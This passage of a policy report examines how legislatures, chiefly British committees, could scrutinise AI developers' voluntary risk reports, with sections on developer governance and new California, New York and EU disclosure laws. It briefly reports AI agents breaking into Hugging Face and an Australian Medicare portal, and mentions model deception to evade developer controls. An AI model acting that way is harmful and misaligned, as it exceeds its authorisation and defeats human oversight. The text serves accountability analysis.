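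In July 2016 the Commons business committee published a harsh report on the warehouse of the retailer Sports Direct, where agency staff had been earning less than the minimum wage. The company itself replied in September, just before its annual shareholders' meeting, by publishing a review by its lawyers and promising to offer guaranteed hours to casual shop staff. No rule required it to respond, but its investors were angry and its founder had already admitted some of the failings to MPs.

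The Crosby and Sports Direct cases show only that private people and firms sometimes answer a committee. There is no figure for companies equivalent to Russell and Benton's 40%. A committee that asked developers for formal replies could produce the first such figures.

### A cycle for one risk report

The table below sets out a possible cycle for the British Parliament, starting on the day a developer publishes a risk report. The timings are proposals, but British committees already carry out several of the steps.

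| Day | Step | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Committees agree which of them will lead | Existing rules allow it; no standing agreement for AI |
| 0 | The developer publishes its risk report, and the committee saves a copy | Yes, where developers choose to publish |
| 14 | Specialists publish a short technical note | Proposal |
| 21 | The committee sends up to ten questions and publishes them | Yes, though not tied to a particular risk report |
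| 35 | The developer answers in writing | Yes, as a request |
| 42 | Hearing | Yes, by invitation |
| 63 | The committee publishes numbered findings | Yes, but more slowly and mainly for ministers |
| 93 | The developer accepts each finding or explains why not | Proposal |
| 14 days after the next risk report | The committee checks what has changed | Proposal; the Public Accounts Committee does this for government |

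#### Choosing a lead committee

At least four British committees could claim the subject. Besides the business committee, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister in September, and the Treasury Committee had asked the National Cyber Security Centre about advanced models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also appeared in September. The minister's position makes responsibility even less clear, since the science committee addressed its letter to him at both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

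If several committees question developers separately, developers could give each one a partial answer and refer it to the others. Parliament solved this problem for arms exports by having four Commons committees meet together, and that work later passed to a subcommittee of the business committee. The business committee is the obvious one to lead on AI too, because it has an open inquiry. The other committees could contribute questions.

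#### The technical note

Before MPs read the risk report, someone with relevant expertise should read it and write them a note of no more than ten pages, covering the main claims, the evidence, the redactions and any changes of wording. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology or an adviser appointed by the committee could write the note, with comments from AISI and outside evaluators. The developer could have two days to correct factual errors, as departments do with the National Audit Office's drafts, but no say over the conclusions.

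A committee could go further and ask specialists to grade developers. In 2020 the Commons health committee proposed a panel of independent experts to judge the government's progress on its promises. The panel uses ratings from "outstanding" to "inadequate", like those for British hospitals, and in 2021 it rated maternity services "requires improvement". The same method would work for a developer's promises, such as Anthropic's published safety goals, because the promises and their deadlines are on record.

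#### Questions and the hearing

The developer would have two weeks to answer the committee's questions and another week to prepare for the hearing. These three weeks match the 21 days between the business committee's invitation and its hearing in 2026.

The committee should also follow the Public Accounts Committee in asking for a particular person to give evidence. Accounting officers answer personally to MPs for their organisation's spending, and Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Officer. If a company sends a policy executive instead, the committee can at least publish the name of the person it asked for.

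#### Findings and the reply

Each finding should be short, numbered and addressed to either the developer or the government. In its reply, the developer would accept the finding and give a date, accept part of it and identify the part it doesn't accept, or reject it and give a reason. British stock market rules already make listed companies follow a code of good governance or explain why they don't, so company boards know the principle. Boards can also give empty explanations, so the committee should reject any explanation that would fit a different finding equally well.

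Suppose the committee finds the ratings "low" and "very low" in Anthropic's reports too vague, and asks for the range of probabilities behind each. Anthropic could give the ranges in its next report. It could also refuse, perhaps arguing, as Google's witness did in New York, that the science can't support precise numbers. That would be a legitimate reply. MPs could ask METR whether it agreed, and the next committee would have Anthropic's reason on record.

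The developer would have 30 days to reply, half the time the government gets, because it would be answering questions about its own document. Government departments often have to consult each other and the Treasury. A developer that needed longer could send an interim reply, as the Commons Procedure Committee once proposed for departments.

The committee could print the developer's reply as an appendix to a special report, as it does with government replies. If the developer sent nothing, the committee could print the findings with the reply column left blank.

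#### The check

After the next risk report, the committee would publish a table of each finding, the developer's reply and what the new report shows. Ministers have recently accepted the case for a similar list for public inquiries. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from The Rt Hon Sir Alan Campbell MP* (2025) reports that the government acknowledged often accepting inquiries' recommendations without carrying them out, and that it had set up an online database of its responses.

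### Testing the cycle on real dates

The business committee wrote to the developers on 22 September 2026, held its hearing on 13 October, agreed its report on 10 November and published it on 18 November, 57 days after the letters. That is quick for a select committee, but the process included no time to study a particular safety report.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It published a system card with the model, not a risk report, but the release is a fair test of speed. The proposed cycle would have run like this:

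| Date in 2026 | Proposed cycle | What actually happened around then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Clock starts | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with its system card |
| 17 September | Technical note | OpenAI has already revised the card, on 9 September |
| 24 September | Questions | The business committee has just invited the developers |
| 8 October | Written answers | OpenAI has cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
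| 15 October | Hearing | The business committee questions four developers on 13 October |
| 5 November | Findings | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra during the month |
| 5 December | OpenAI's reply | GPT-6.2 Astra is already on sale |

The committee's actual report came 76 days after Astra's release, so the proposed cycle would have delivered its findings only 13 days sooner. The reply would also have been about a model that OpenAI had already superseded. The cycle would be hard to shorten further without sending MPs into a hearing unprepared.

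MPs therefore can't use the cycle to decide whether a model is safe to release. In Britain only AISI, which tested Astra before its release, can give a warning that early. MPs should use the cycle to examine things that last longer than a model, such as how a developer sets its thresholds, who can overrule a failed test and whether the company corrects mistakes it has admitted. In its card for Astra, for example, OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in how it monitored its agents. A finding about those weaknesses would still have been useful in December, because OpenAI would need to monitor GPT-6.2 Astra as well.

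New models would also appear mid-cycle, and the committee should let members ask about them. At the hearing on 13 October, MPs learned more from OpenAI's explanation of a model it had just cancelled than they would have from a session on Astra alone.

Risk reports fit the cycle better, because Anthropic publishes them only every three to six months. The next report after the August edition should appear between November 2026 and February 2027. If the gap is six months, the developer has about three months after its reply to make the changes it has promised. If the gap is three months, the reply on day 93 comes too late for the next report. The developer would still have four weeks to respond after receiving the findings on day 63, and could put its reply in the new report.

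### What would get in the way

The parliamentary calendar is one problem. The Commons doesn't sit for most of August, when Anthropic published its report, and it usually takes another break in the autumn for the party conferences. Specialists can write a note and a chair can send questions during a break, but hearings would often have to wait. A general election would stop the cycle, because committees cease to exist when Parliament dissolves. This happened in May 2024, when the science committee published its report on AI two days before the dissolution.

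Time is even scarcer. If five developers each published a risk report every three to six months, the committee would receive between 10 and 20 a year. Its 11 members also have to scrutinise a large government department. It could give each developer one full cycle a year and produce only a technical note on the other reports, with the option of a hearing if something serious turned up.

A cycle that starts with a risk report would also be unfair to the companies that publish one, because Anthropic would face regular hearings while a secretive rival faced none. The committee should therefore schedule every developer and, where there is no risk report, begin with questions about what the developer hasn't published. The fashion retailers' experience suggests that comparing companies also encourages the reluctant ones to reply.

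### Has anyone proposed this?

No legislature or developer appears to have published a proposal for the whole cycle. In 2024 the science committee came closest to an accept-or-explain rule when it asked the government to name any developer that had refused access to its models and to give the developer's reasons. Ministers would have obtained and published those reasons, which would have covered only access, and companies would not have had to reply to MPs.

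Burnham told the Liaison Committee on 30 November 2026 that he wanted international agreement on four points. One, according to LBC, is that developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. His list does not mention parliaments, so MPs who want developers to answer to them as well will have to ask for it. They could do so before Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies begins in 2027. The business committee has asked ministers to publish their objectives for the presidency within three months of its report, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

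The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's plans come closest to a cycle in practice. The committee has said that it will publish focused reports, time its work to inform decisions by government and industry, and test their accounts against independent evidence. *Guardrails for growth* is the first report in the series. The committee could add the missing step, a reply from developers, without any change to the law. It could send its findings to the four developers and ask each for a written reply by 18 January, when the government's reply is due.

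## What follows from developers being private and unelected?

A developer that answered every committee finding on time would still be a private company defending rules it wrote for itself. The lawmakers questioning it did not appoint its leaders and can't dismiss them. Some critics conclude that scrutiny of voluntary reports is hollow, while the White House and parts of the industry would rather let the companies regulate themselves. A precise definition of accountability helps in judging both views.

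### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European officials, but his definition isn't limited to governments.

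Publishing information doesn't by itself make a developer accountable, because an author who writes for everyone need not answer to anyone in particular, though people often call this accountability. A system card on a company's website therefore only gives a committee material to work with.

Consultation is not accountability, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done. By this test, much of the London hearing on 13 October 2026 was consultation. When MPs asked the four developers whether safety rules should be mandatory, the witnesses gave opinions about a future law. OpenAI did give an account when it explained why it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, because that was the company's own decision.

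The table compares a developer with two kinds of public body that legislatures already question.

| | Minister | Central bank | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it explains itself | A minister who refuses risks losing office | The law or a treaty requires it | It chooses to, or fears looking evasive |
| Who sets the standard | Parliament, and in the end the voters | A legislature or government | The company |
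| Who can ask questions | Any member, regularly | Committees, on a timetable | Any member, though the company need not reply |
| Possible consequences | Dismissal, or defeat in a vote or an election | A changed mandate, or new leaders | Bad publicity, new laws, or action by investors or prosecutors |

A developer meets parts of the test more easily than critics might expect. Bovens accepts that an actor's obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit, and a later paper, *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, also includes moral and practical obligations. The consequences can be as mild as having to explain yourself in front of television cameras, and they can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, usually can't punish anyone but can prompt a parliament to act.

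But Bovens also requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward, rather than free to give any account it likes. Developers mostly are free to do so, because they decide what goes into a report and usually which employee answers questions about it. A minister who appears before MPs takes the blame for what officials did, whereas a policy executive who appears for a developer neither made the decision nor takes the blame for it.

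A legislature's strongest sanction against a developer is to pass a law, which is slow. A general law also binds more careful developers, so it can't single out the company that behaved badly in the way a prime minister can dismiss one minister and keep the rest.

The second row of the table matters most. The Bank of England decides interest rates by itself, but it can't change its inflation target, currently 2%, which the government sets. Anthropic, by contrast, narrowed its own threshold for automated research in July 2026. Its reasons may have been good, but it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree to the change.

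Central banks have some freedom to set their own targets. The US Federal Reserve chose its 2% inflation target, though it did so to meet goals that Congress had written into law. A legislature could similarly set the goal for AI developers and let them propose the measurements.

### Who can overrule a developer's leaders?

If voters can't remove a developer's chief executive, it matters who can. The answer differs a good deal between companies.

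#### OpenAI

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* explains that such a company must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders and report annually on the benefits it provides. But its board decides how to weigh those interests.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI's recapitalization go ahead after winning a series of commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets them out. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the company's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not the interests of stockholders.

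OpenAI's foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model even if the company's thresholds would allow it. No committee of Congress or Parliament has as strong a power over a developer. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all the company's board meetings but isn't a director.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that the company had not resisted. The public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee.

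The campaign also found reasons to doubt the committee's independence and capacity. It found no public sign that the committee has its own staff, and the members serve part-time. Apart from Kolter, every foundation director at the time of the review also sat on the company's board, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves. Two newer directors run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap between the boards as a way to avoid fragmented governance.

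OpenAI had promised that, within a year of its restructuring, the foundation's board would have a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was joining its board. His appointment keeps the promise only if he stays off the company's board.

A board's formal power to remove a chief executive is of little use if employees and investors would leave with him. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

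#### Anthropic

Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust a special class of shares with the power to elect and remove some directors. The trust was to choose one of five directors at first and eventually three, a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It also receives advance notice of certain important decisions. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangements are meant to insulate the trustees from financial interest in the company. The trustees receive a salary but no shares, according to a press report by Weinberg.

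In October 2026 Anthropic filed papers for its planned share sale. Fortune reported that the trust elects a majority of the board, while a single share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. That control ends if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days.

New public shareholders will have almost no say. That could protect safety, since investors who want faster releases can't outvote the founders. It could also protect the founders from investors who think they are taking too many risks.

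The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, which makes an earlier criticism relevant again. Before the filing, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or change the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. A committee could ask Anthropic who must consent to an amendment, and whether the trustees have ever used their power against the chief executive's wishes.

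Unlike OpenAI's committee, the trust doesn't have a direct power to stop a release. It would have to work through the directors it elects.

#### Meta, Google and SpaceXAI

The White House accord asks each company to have an independent board committee receive safety reports, but a committee's independence is limited if one shareholder chooses the board. Weinberg reported that Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares, so nobody can remove him without his consent. Google's two founders hold about half of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. SpaceX gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it sold shares to the public in June 2026.

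None of these arrangements gives the public a vote. OpenAI's comes closest. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". But only Delaware's voters, about a million people, elect the attorney general.

### Who should set the limits?

The case for self-policing is serious. Developers understand their models better than legislators do, and they can act within days, while laws take years. They have also held back when no law required it. OpenAI cancelled a finished model in September. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the next stage of developing its latest model, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

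Some legislators also point to competition with China. At the Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, the Republicans Joni Ernst and Rick Scott both stressed that America must not fall behind, MeriTalk reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson has described Congress's role as a "partnership" with the companies, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

Donald Trump's version relies more on trust in himself than on trust in companies. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This is a claim about democratic control, since Americans elected him and can hold his party responsible at the next election. But it leaves out Congress, and relying on a president's personal judgement gives nobody a published standard to check.

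Self-policing is weak because a company's restraint has to survive competition. Anthropic gave this as its reason for abandoning its promise to keep risk acceptable whatever its rivals did. OpenAI has reached a similar view. In September its chief global affairs officer acknowledged that leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He called this "private governance" and wanted democratically accountable standards to replace it.

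Others reach the same conclusion because they distrust the companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, told the Associated Press that the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive showed why Congress had to pass laws. In Britain, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a campaign for binding rules by December 2025, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The House of Commons business committee has since concluded that ministers, who answer to Parliament, should decide what risks society accepts.

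The moral argument for legislative scrutiny is that people who own no shares in a developer bear part of the risk, so the developer shouldn't decide alone how much risk is worth taking. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* compares AI with medicines, whose makers aren't allowed to decide in private whether they have tested them enough.

Elected bodies won't necessarily choose stricter limits than the companies would. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, yet the president they elected wants to win the AI race. The case for elected control is that voters can correct a bad limit, which they can't do when a company sets it.

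Senator Josh Hawley would instead make developers liable when they recklessly design agents that cause harm, and he opposes letting the companies help write the rules. Under this "If you break it, you pay for it" approach, Congress doesn't have to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, or whether AI could end the world, which Hawley says he doesn't know. In Bovens's terms, liability supplies the missing consequence. But it works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay for those afterwards.

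### Does scrutiny legitimise private decisions?

A committee that asks Anthropic whether it has crossed its threshold for automated research is assuming that the threshold is the right one, although no elected person chose a doubling in the pace of progress as the point at which to worry. The more seriously MPs examine such numbers, the more official the numbers look. A minister can then point to the reports and hearings as evidence that the voluntary system works.

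When MPs asked about Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, the minister praised Google's latest safety framework in his or her answer, so the company's own document became, on a small scale, part of the government's defence.

In 2026, close scrutiny of the voluntary system mostly seems to have made lawmakers less willing to rely on it. The British business committee questioned developers under a voluntary system and then recommended a law, as its chair, Liam Byrne, evidently intended. An Australian parliamentary inquiry into AI also proposed binding rules.

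The risk remains for committees that check only whether a company has followed its own policy. They can reduce it by also asking each time whether the policy was strict enough. It would also help to say in every report that the committee has not approved the model, as AISI's director says of his institute's tests. If a committee avoided the documents for fear of endorsing them, the company's standards would still be in place, and fewer people would read them.

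### Does scrutiny punish candour?

Companies that publish more give lawmakers more to ask about, as OpenAI and Anthropic found in August 2026. When Byrne invited four developers to London that autumn, he did not include SpaceXAI, although its AI business, then called xAI, had tied for the lowest score in the 2025 transparency index. SpaceXAI may matter less to British policy than the companies he invited, but a company that prefers to say little could conclude that publishing less helps it avoid questions.

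Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, meaning a willingness to be open and answer for what you do, from accountability as a mechanism through which someone else can make you answer. Anthropic showed the virtue when it disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for eleven months. If the mechanism operates only on developers that are already open, it will discourage openness.

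Companies do promise less when they can be penalised for breaking a promise. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain found it weaker than the company's voluntary framework in several respects. Under the voluntary framework, for instance, OpenAI works with outside evaluators, whereas under the legal one it only "may" seek their input. The voluntary framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, which the legal one largely does not.

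This is better evidence about legal penalties than about lawmakers' questions, which have not stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from publishing unflattering assessments. The stronger reply to the argument is that scrutiny doesn't have to consist of blame. Bovens points out that many forums judge an actor's conduct favourably and even reward it. A committee could say in its findings which disclosures it found useful, and treat a problem more leniently if the company reported it promptly than if a journalist revealed it.

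A committee should still ask hard questions about what the company disclosed. If it went easy on Anthropic's filters because Anthropic had been honest about them, it would be rewarding candour at the expense of safety. The fair approach is to ask companies that have stayed silent the same questions, starting with whether they have ever had a similar failure.

### Do companies shape their own scrutiny?

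Developers have much of the expertise that legislators need and a commercial interest in what legislators conclude. In 2024, according to the Society for Computers & Law, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulators. Developers also have more money and staff for the subject than any select committee.

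Developers' influence can work for or against regulation. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told City AM in December 2025 that companies were lobbying to stall regulation. By September 2026, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules and had endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to support.

That request deserves suspicion as well. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and that a well-funded developer already does everything on OpenAI's list. OpenAI can afford independent testing, for example, more easily than a smaller competitor can. OpenAI answers that the rules should cover only the few laboratories with the most capable models, which would spare small firms. TechRadar accepts that the proposal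 serves OpenAI's interests but thinks it may be right anyway.

When an AI company proposes legislation, lawmakers can ask what the company would have to stop doing if Congress adopted it. If the answer is nothing, the proposal may still be worth adopting, because it would prevent the company from dropping its current practices later and would bind its rivals too, but it wouldn't reduce the risk the company poses today.

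Developers also disagree with each other, so legislators can ask one developer what is wrong with a bill that another favours. Gold and Wu reported in September that OpenAI favoured talks in the Senate Commerce Committee on a bipartisan bill. Anthropic was sceptical, as were Democrats and safety groups, who thought the talks might let the industry police itself.

#### The chair of ARIA

Influence is harder to manage when the same people work for both government and AI developers. At the start of September 2026, Matt Clifford joined Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America, intending to remain chair of ARIA, the public research agency. He had previously written the British government's AI action plan and helped set up the body that became AISI.

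The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that the business department had reviewed the arrangement and approved safeguards. Clifford would withdraw from any ARIA business that raised a conflict of interest. ARIA holds licences to use products from Anthropic and other AI companies, but Clifford had no part in its commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in her letter of 4 September to the AI minister. Three days later Clifford announced that he was stepping down. He said it was his own decision, made to avoid distracting from ARIA's work, but The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. He agreed to stay until 6 November at the minister's request, so the agency's chair was still working for one of its suppliers for two more months.

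Nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* quotes his explanation for the move, that decisions about AI "shouldn't be made by any one actor" and that people everywhere should have a say. His explanation is compatible with the argument for elected control, though it is odd for a company's lobbyist to put that argument into practice.

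Onwurah's letter appears to have achieved more in three days than most letters to developers have in months. Her committee had no power over Anthropic, but it did have plenty of influence over who runs a public agency. She has kept pressing the government for its conflict assessments. Her best question to the minister was whether any conflict would be too serious to solve by recusal, where the person withdraws from particular decisions. The UK government was more open about an earlier case. Ian Hogarth, an investor who chaired AISI and its predecessor, accepted limits on his investments when he was appointed in June 2023, and the government published the main terms.

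#### The peer who spoke for Anthropic

Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic's witness in London, was chief of staff to the former prime minister Rishi Sunak. When he joined the company in 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, the official body that vetted such moves, barred him from any dealings with the British government on Anthropic's behalf for two years after he left office (*Advice Letter*, 2025). That period had ended by the time he gave evidence to MPs in October 2026.

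A second rule still bars members of the Lords from lobbying for pay, and Booth-Smith told the advisory committee that he would keep following it after the two years. Anthropic had hired someone else to deal with the British government. Giving evidence in public, at a committee's invitation and under his employer's name, is different from privately lobbying a minister, and there is no sign that he broke a rule.

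Booth-Smith was still a poor choice of witness, because he sits in the Parliament that was questioning the company. If ministers introduce the AI safety bill that the committee later recommended, he will have to decide whether to take part in debates on it, and declare his interest if he does. The committee could avoid the problem by asking companies not to send sitting legislators.

Booth-Smith is one of several former British politicians and advisers to join the industry. Sunak advises Anthropic, but assured the same advisory body that he would not advise on specific British policies. The former chancellor George Osborne works for OpenAI. The companies gain people who know how ministers think. MPs could ask each developer for a list of the former ministers, advisers and officials it employs, so that they know when a company's advice comes from one of them.

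### What claim does a legislature have on a foreign company?

Most leading developers are American. Their leaders answer to American directors and, if they break the law, to American prosecutors. On one view, a British or Australian committee should therefore leave the questioning to Congress, because its own voters have no authority over these leaders.

Bovens's definition of accountability doesn't require a forum to have appointed the people it questions. Courts and professional tribunals hold people they didn't appoint to account. A legislature can therefore base its claim to question developers on what happens to its voters. Australians had no say in OpenAI's test procedures, but one of OpenAI's agents got into their Medicare statistics portal.

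AI models are also less tied to national borders than the companies that build them. Rob Sherman of Meta told a British committee in February that his company doesn't build separate models for different countries, Computer Weekly reported, and Ginny Badanes of Microsoft called advanced AI "transnational by design". A release decision made in California therefore, in effect, applies in Britain too.

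Developers have also chosen to do business abroad. Anthropic signed an agreement with the British government in February 2025 on using its models in public services. In August 2026 it agreed to buy $45 billion of computing power from the British firm Nscale. A company that wants to sell to a government can reasonably expect questions from the legislature that oversees that government's spending.

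Leaving the work to the Americans would also have a practical drawback. The US government's AI testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV. British officials may therefore notice things that American ones miss, if the companies let them see the models.

When Anthropic withheld its latest model from AISI in September, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter in the Commons with the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security and might also help to reduce them, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. He could offer little else because his government had no power to order Anthropic to hand over the model.

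It would also be unfair to a developer if every country whose citizens face a risk could question it, because the company could then owe answers to nearly 200 legislatures with conflicting demands. Bovens calls a milder version of this "the problem of many eyes". Committees in several countries could send one shared list of questions, which would be less work for companies to answer and harder to ignore.

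Foreign legislators can also send their findings to officials with more power over the developer. A British committee that found fault with OpenAI's safety decisions could write to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who negotiated the company's commitments. Delaware's attorney general is supposed to represent all of humanity in this matter, including the committee's constituents.

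## What changes when the law requires safety reports?

California, New York and the European Union have each turned part of the voluntary system into law. SB 53 has applied in California since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Legislators can now count on developers to produce certain documents, but under all three laws the most sensitive information goes confidentially to a government agency, and legislators have only a weak claim to see it.

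### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can publish this summary in a system card. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

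A delay like Google's in publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card would probably be illegal in California now. The law makes an exception for models that a developer shares mainly for evaluation, but that exception would be hard to apply to a model that anyone could use.

A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. It must describe and justify any redactions, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years, so the text will still exist if a committee subpoenas it within that period.

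California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks these rules, makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its own framework. OpenAI has not told House Democrats whether it followed its framework before the break-in at Hugging Face. If it did not, the attorney general could sue. The maximum penalty is modest, at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Developers still write their own frameworks and choose the thresholds in them.

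New York's rules on publication are almost the same. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can consider further publication requirements, such as what developers must disclose after an incident.

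The EU relies more on private disclosure. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, under which they send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, cites the state's public disclosures as an advantage over the European rules.

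### What reaches the legislature

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework; risk summary with each new model | The same | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| Agency only | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Incident reports within 72 hours; the same summaries | Full safety documents; incident reports within 2 to 15 days under the code |
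| Legislature | Annual anonymised reports on incidents and whistleblowing; annual advice on definitions | Annual report with anonymised incidents and any proposed changes to the law | Evaluations of the law every four years |
| Starts | 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; annual reports from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026; evaluations from 2028 |

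In California, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Its annual report for legislators will contain only combined, anonymous figures, so, as Johnson (2025) pointed out, the public won't learn which models pose a threat. The office and the attorney general may also send legislators individual incident reports, but they don't have to, and they must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security.

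The summaries of risks from internal use aren't on the list of documents that officials may send to legislators. New York's office may pass incident reports and these summaries to "other governmental entities", but the law doesn't specify whether this includes the legislature. By law, the annual report goes to the party leaders in both chambers and to the chairs and senior opposition members of two technology committees.

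New York also requires each large developer to name a person responsible for answering inquiries from the office "or other governmental entities". A state committee could reasonably claim to be one of these entities and direct its questions to that person, instead of accepting whichever policy executive the company offers.

California may also let developers comply with its incident rules by following an equivalent federal law, even if that law doesn't require them to report to the state. The Office of Emergency Services could then lose the reports it uses for its annual account. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send copies to its own office.

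### Do legislators see more than before?

Legislators will see more from developers that used to publish little, such as xAI. A developer of xAI's size must now publish a framework and a risk summary, which British MPs can read too.

Developers that already published a lot were doing more than SB 53 requires. Anthropic publicly disclosed the unreleased Model 2 in its August 2026 risk report, but the law requires only a confidential summary of the risks from such models. Legislators had considered a stricter bill. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments took assessments of internally used models out of public disclosure, limited some reportable incidents to those that cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. According to an earlier analysis by the same committee, a previous version would have required annual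 outside audits from 2030.

The narrower definition of an incident mattered within months, when Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that California officials did not think the break-in at Hugging Face had triggered SB 53. The law covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception that helps a model evade its developer's controls and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The agents had hacked another company, but no injuries were reported and nothing suggested damage approaching $1 billion. If the officials are right, the first annual report to the legislature need not mention the incident that prompted most of legislators' questions in 2026.

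OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so it suits this kind of incident better than SB 53. But one case can't show that OpenAI reported the break-in because of the law, especially since it also told the public and the Commission could not yet fine developers in July.

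The legal duties haven't stopped developers from publishing voluntarily. Anthropic's risk report and OpenAI's account of the break-in both appeared after SB 53 took effect. But a company under pressure could treat the legal minimum as enough. OpenAI's separate framework for complying with the law, which critics found weaker than its voluntary one, shows what that minimum might look like.

Whistleblowers can also give legislators information, but the law does less than it could to protect them when they do. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not if they report it to the state legislature. Existing California law protects staff who testify to a public body about a suspected violation of the law, but an employee who tells a state committee about a danger that breaks no law is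 less protected. SB 53's protections don't cover contractors.

The clearest gain is that legislators now have officials to question. A California legislative committee can ask the state's head of emergency services how many reports developers have filed, and why the Hugging Face incident didn't qualify. Members of the European Parliament can ask the Commission what it did after OpenAI's report. These officials may refuse to reveal confidential details, but they can't ignore the legislature as easily as a company can.

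Legislators could scrutinise developers more closely by writing their own access to confidential reports into the law. Members of Congress's intelligence committees already read secret material under strict rules. A state legislature could similarly let a few members read the full incident reports and internal-use summaries in private, then compare them with what developers publish.

### The British committee's plan

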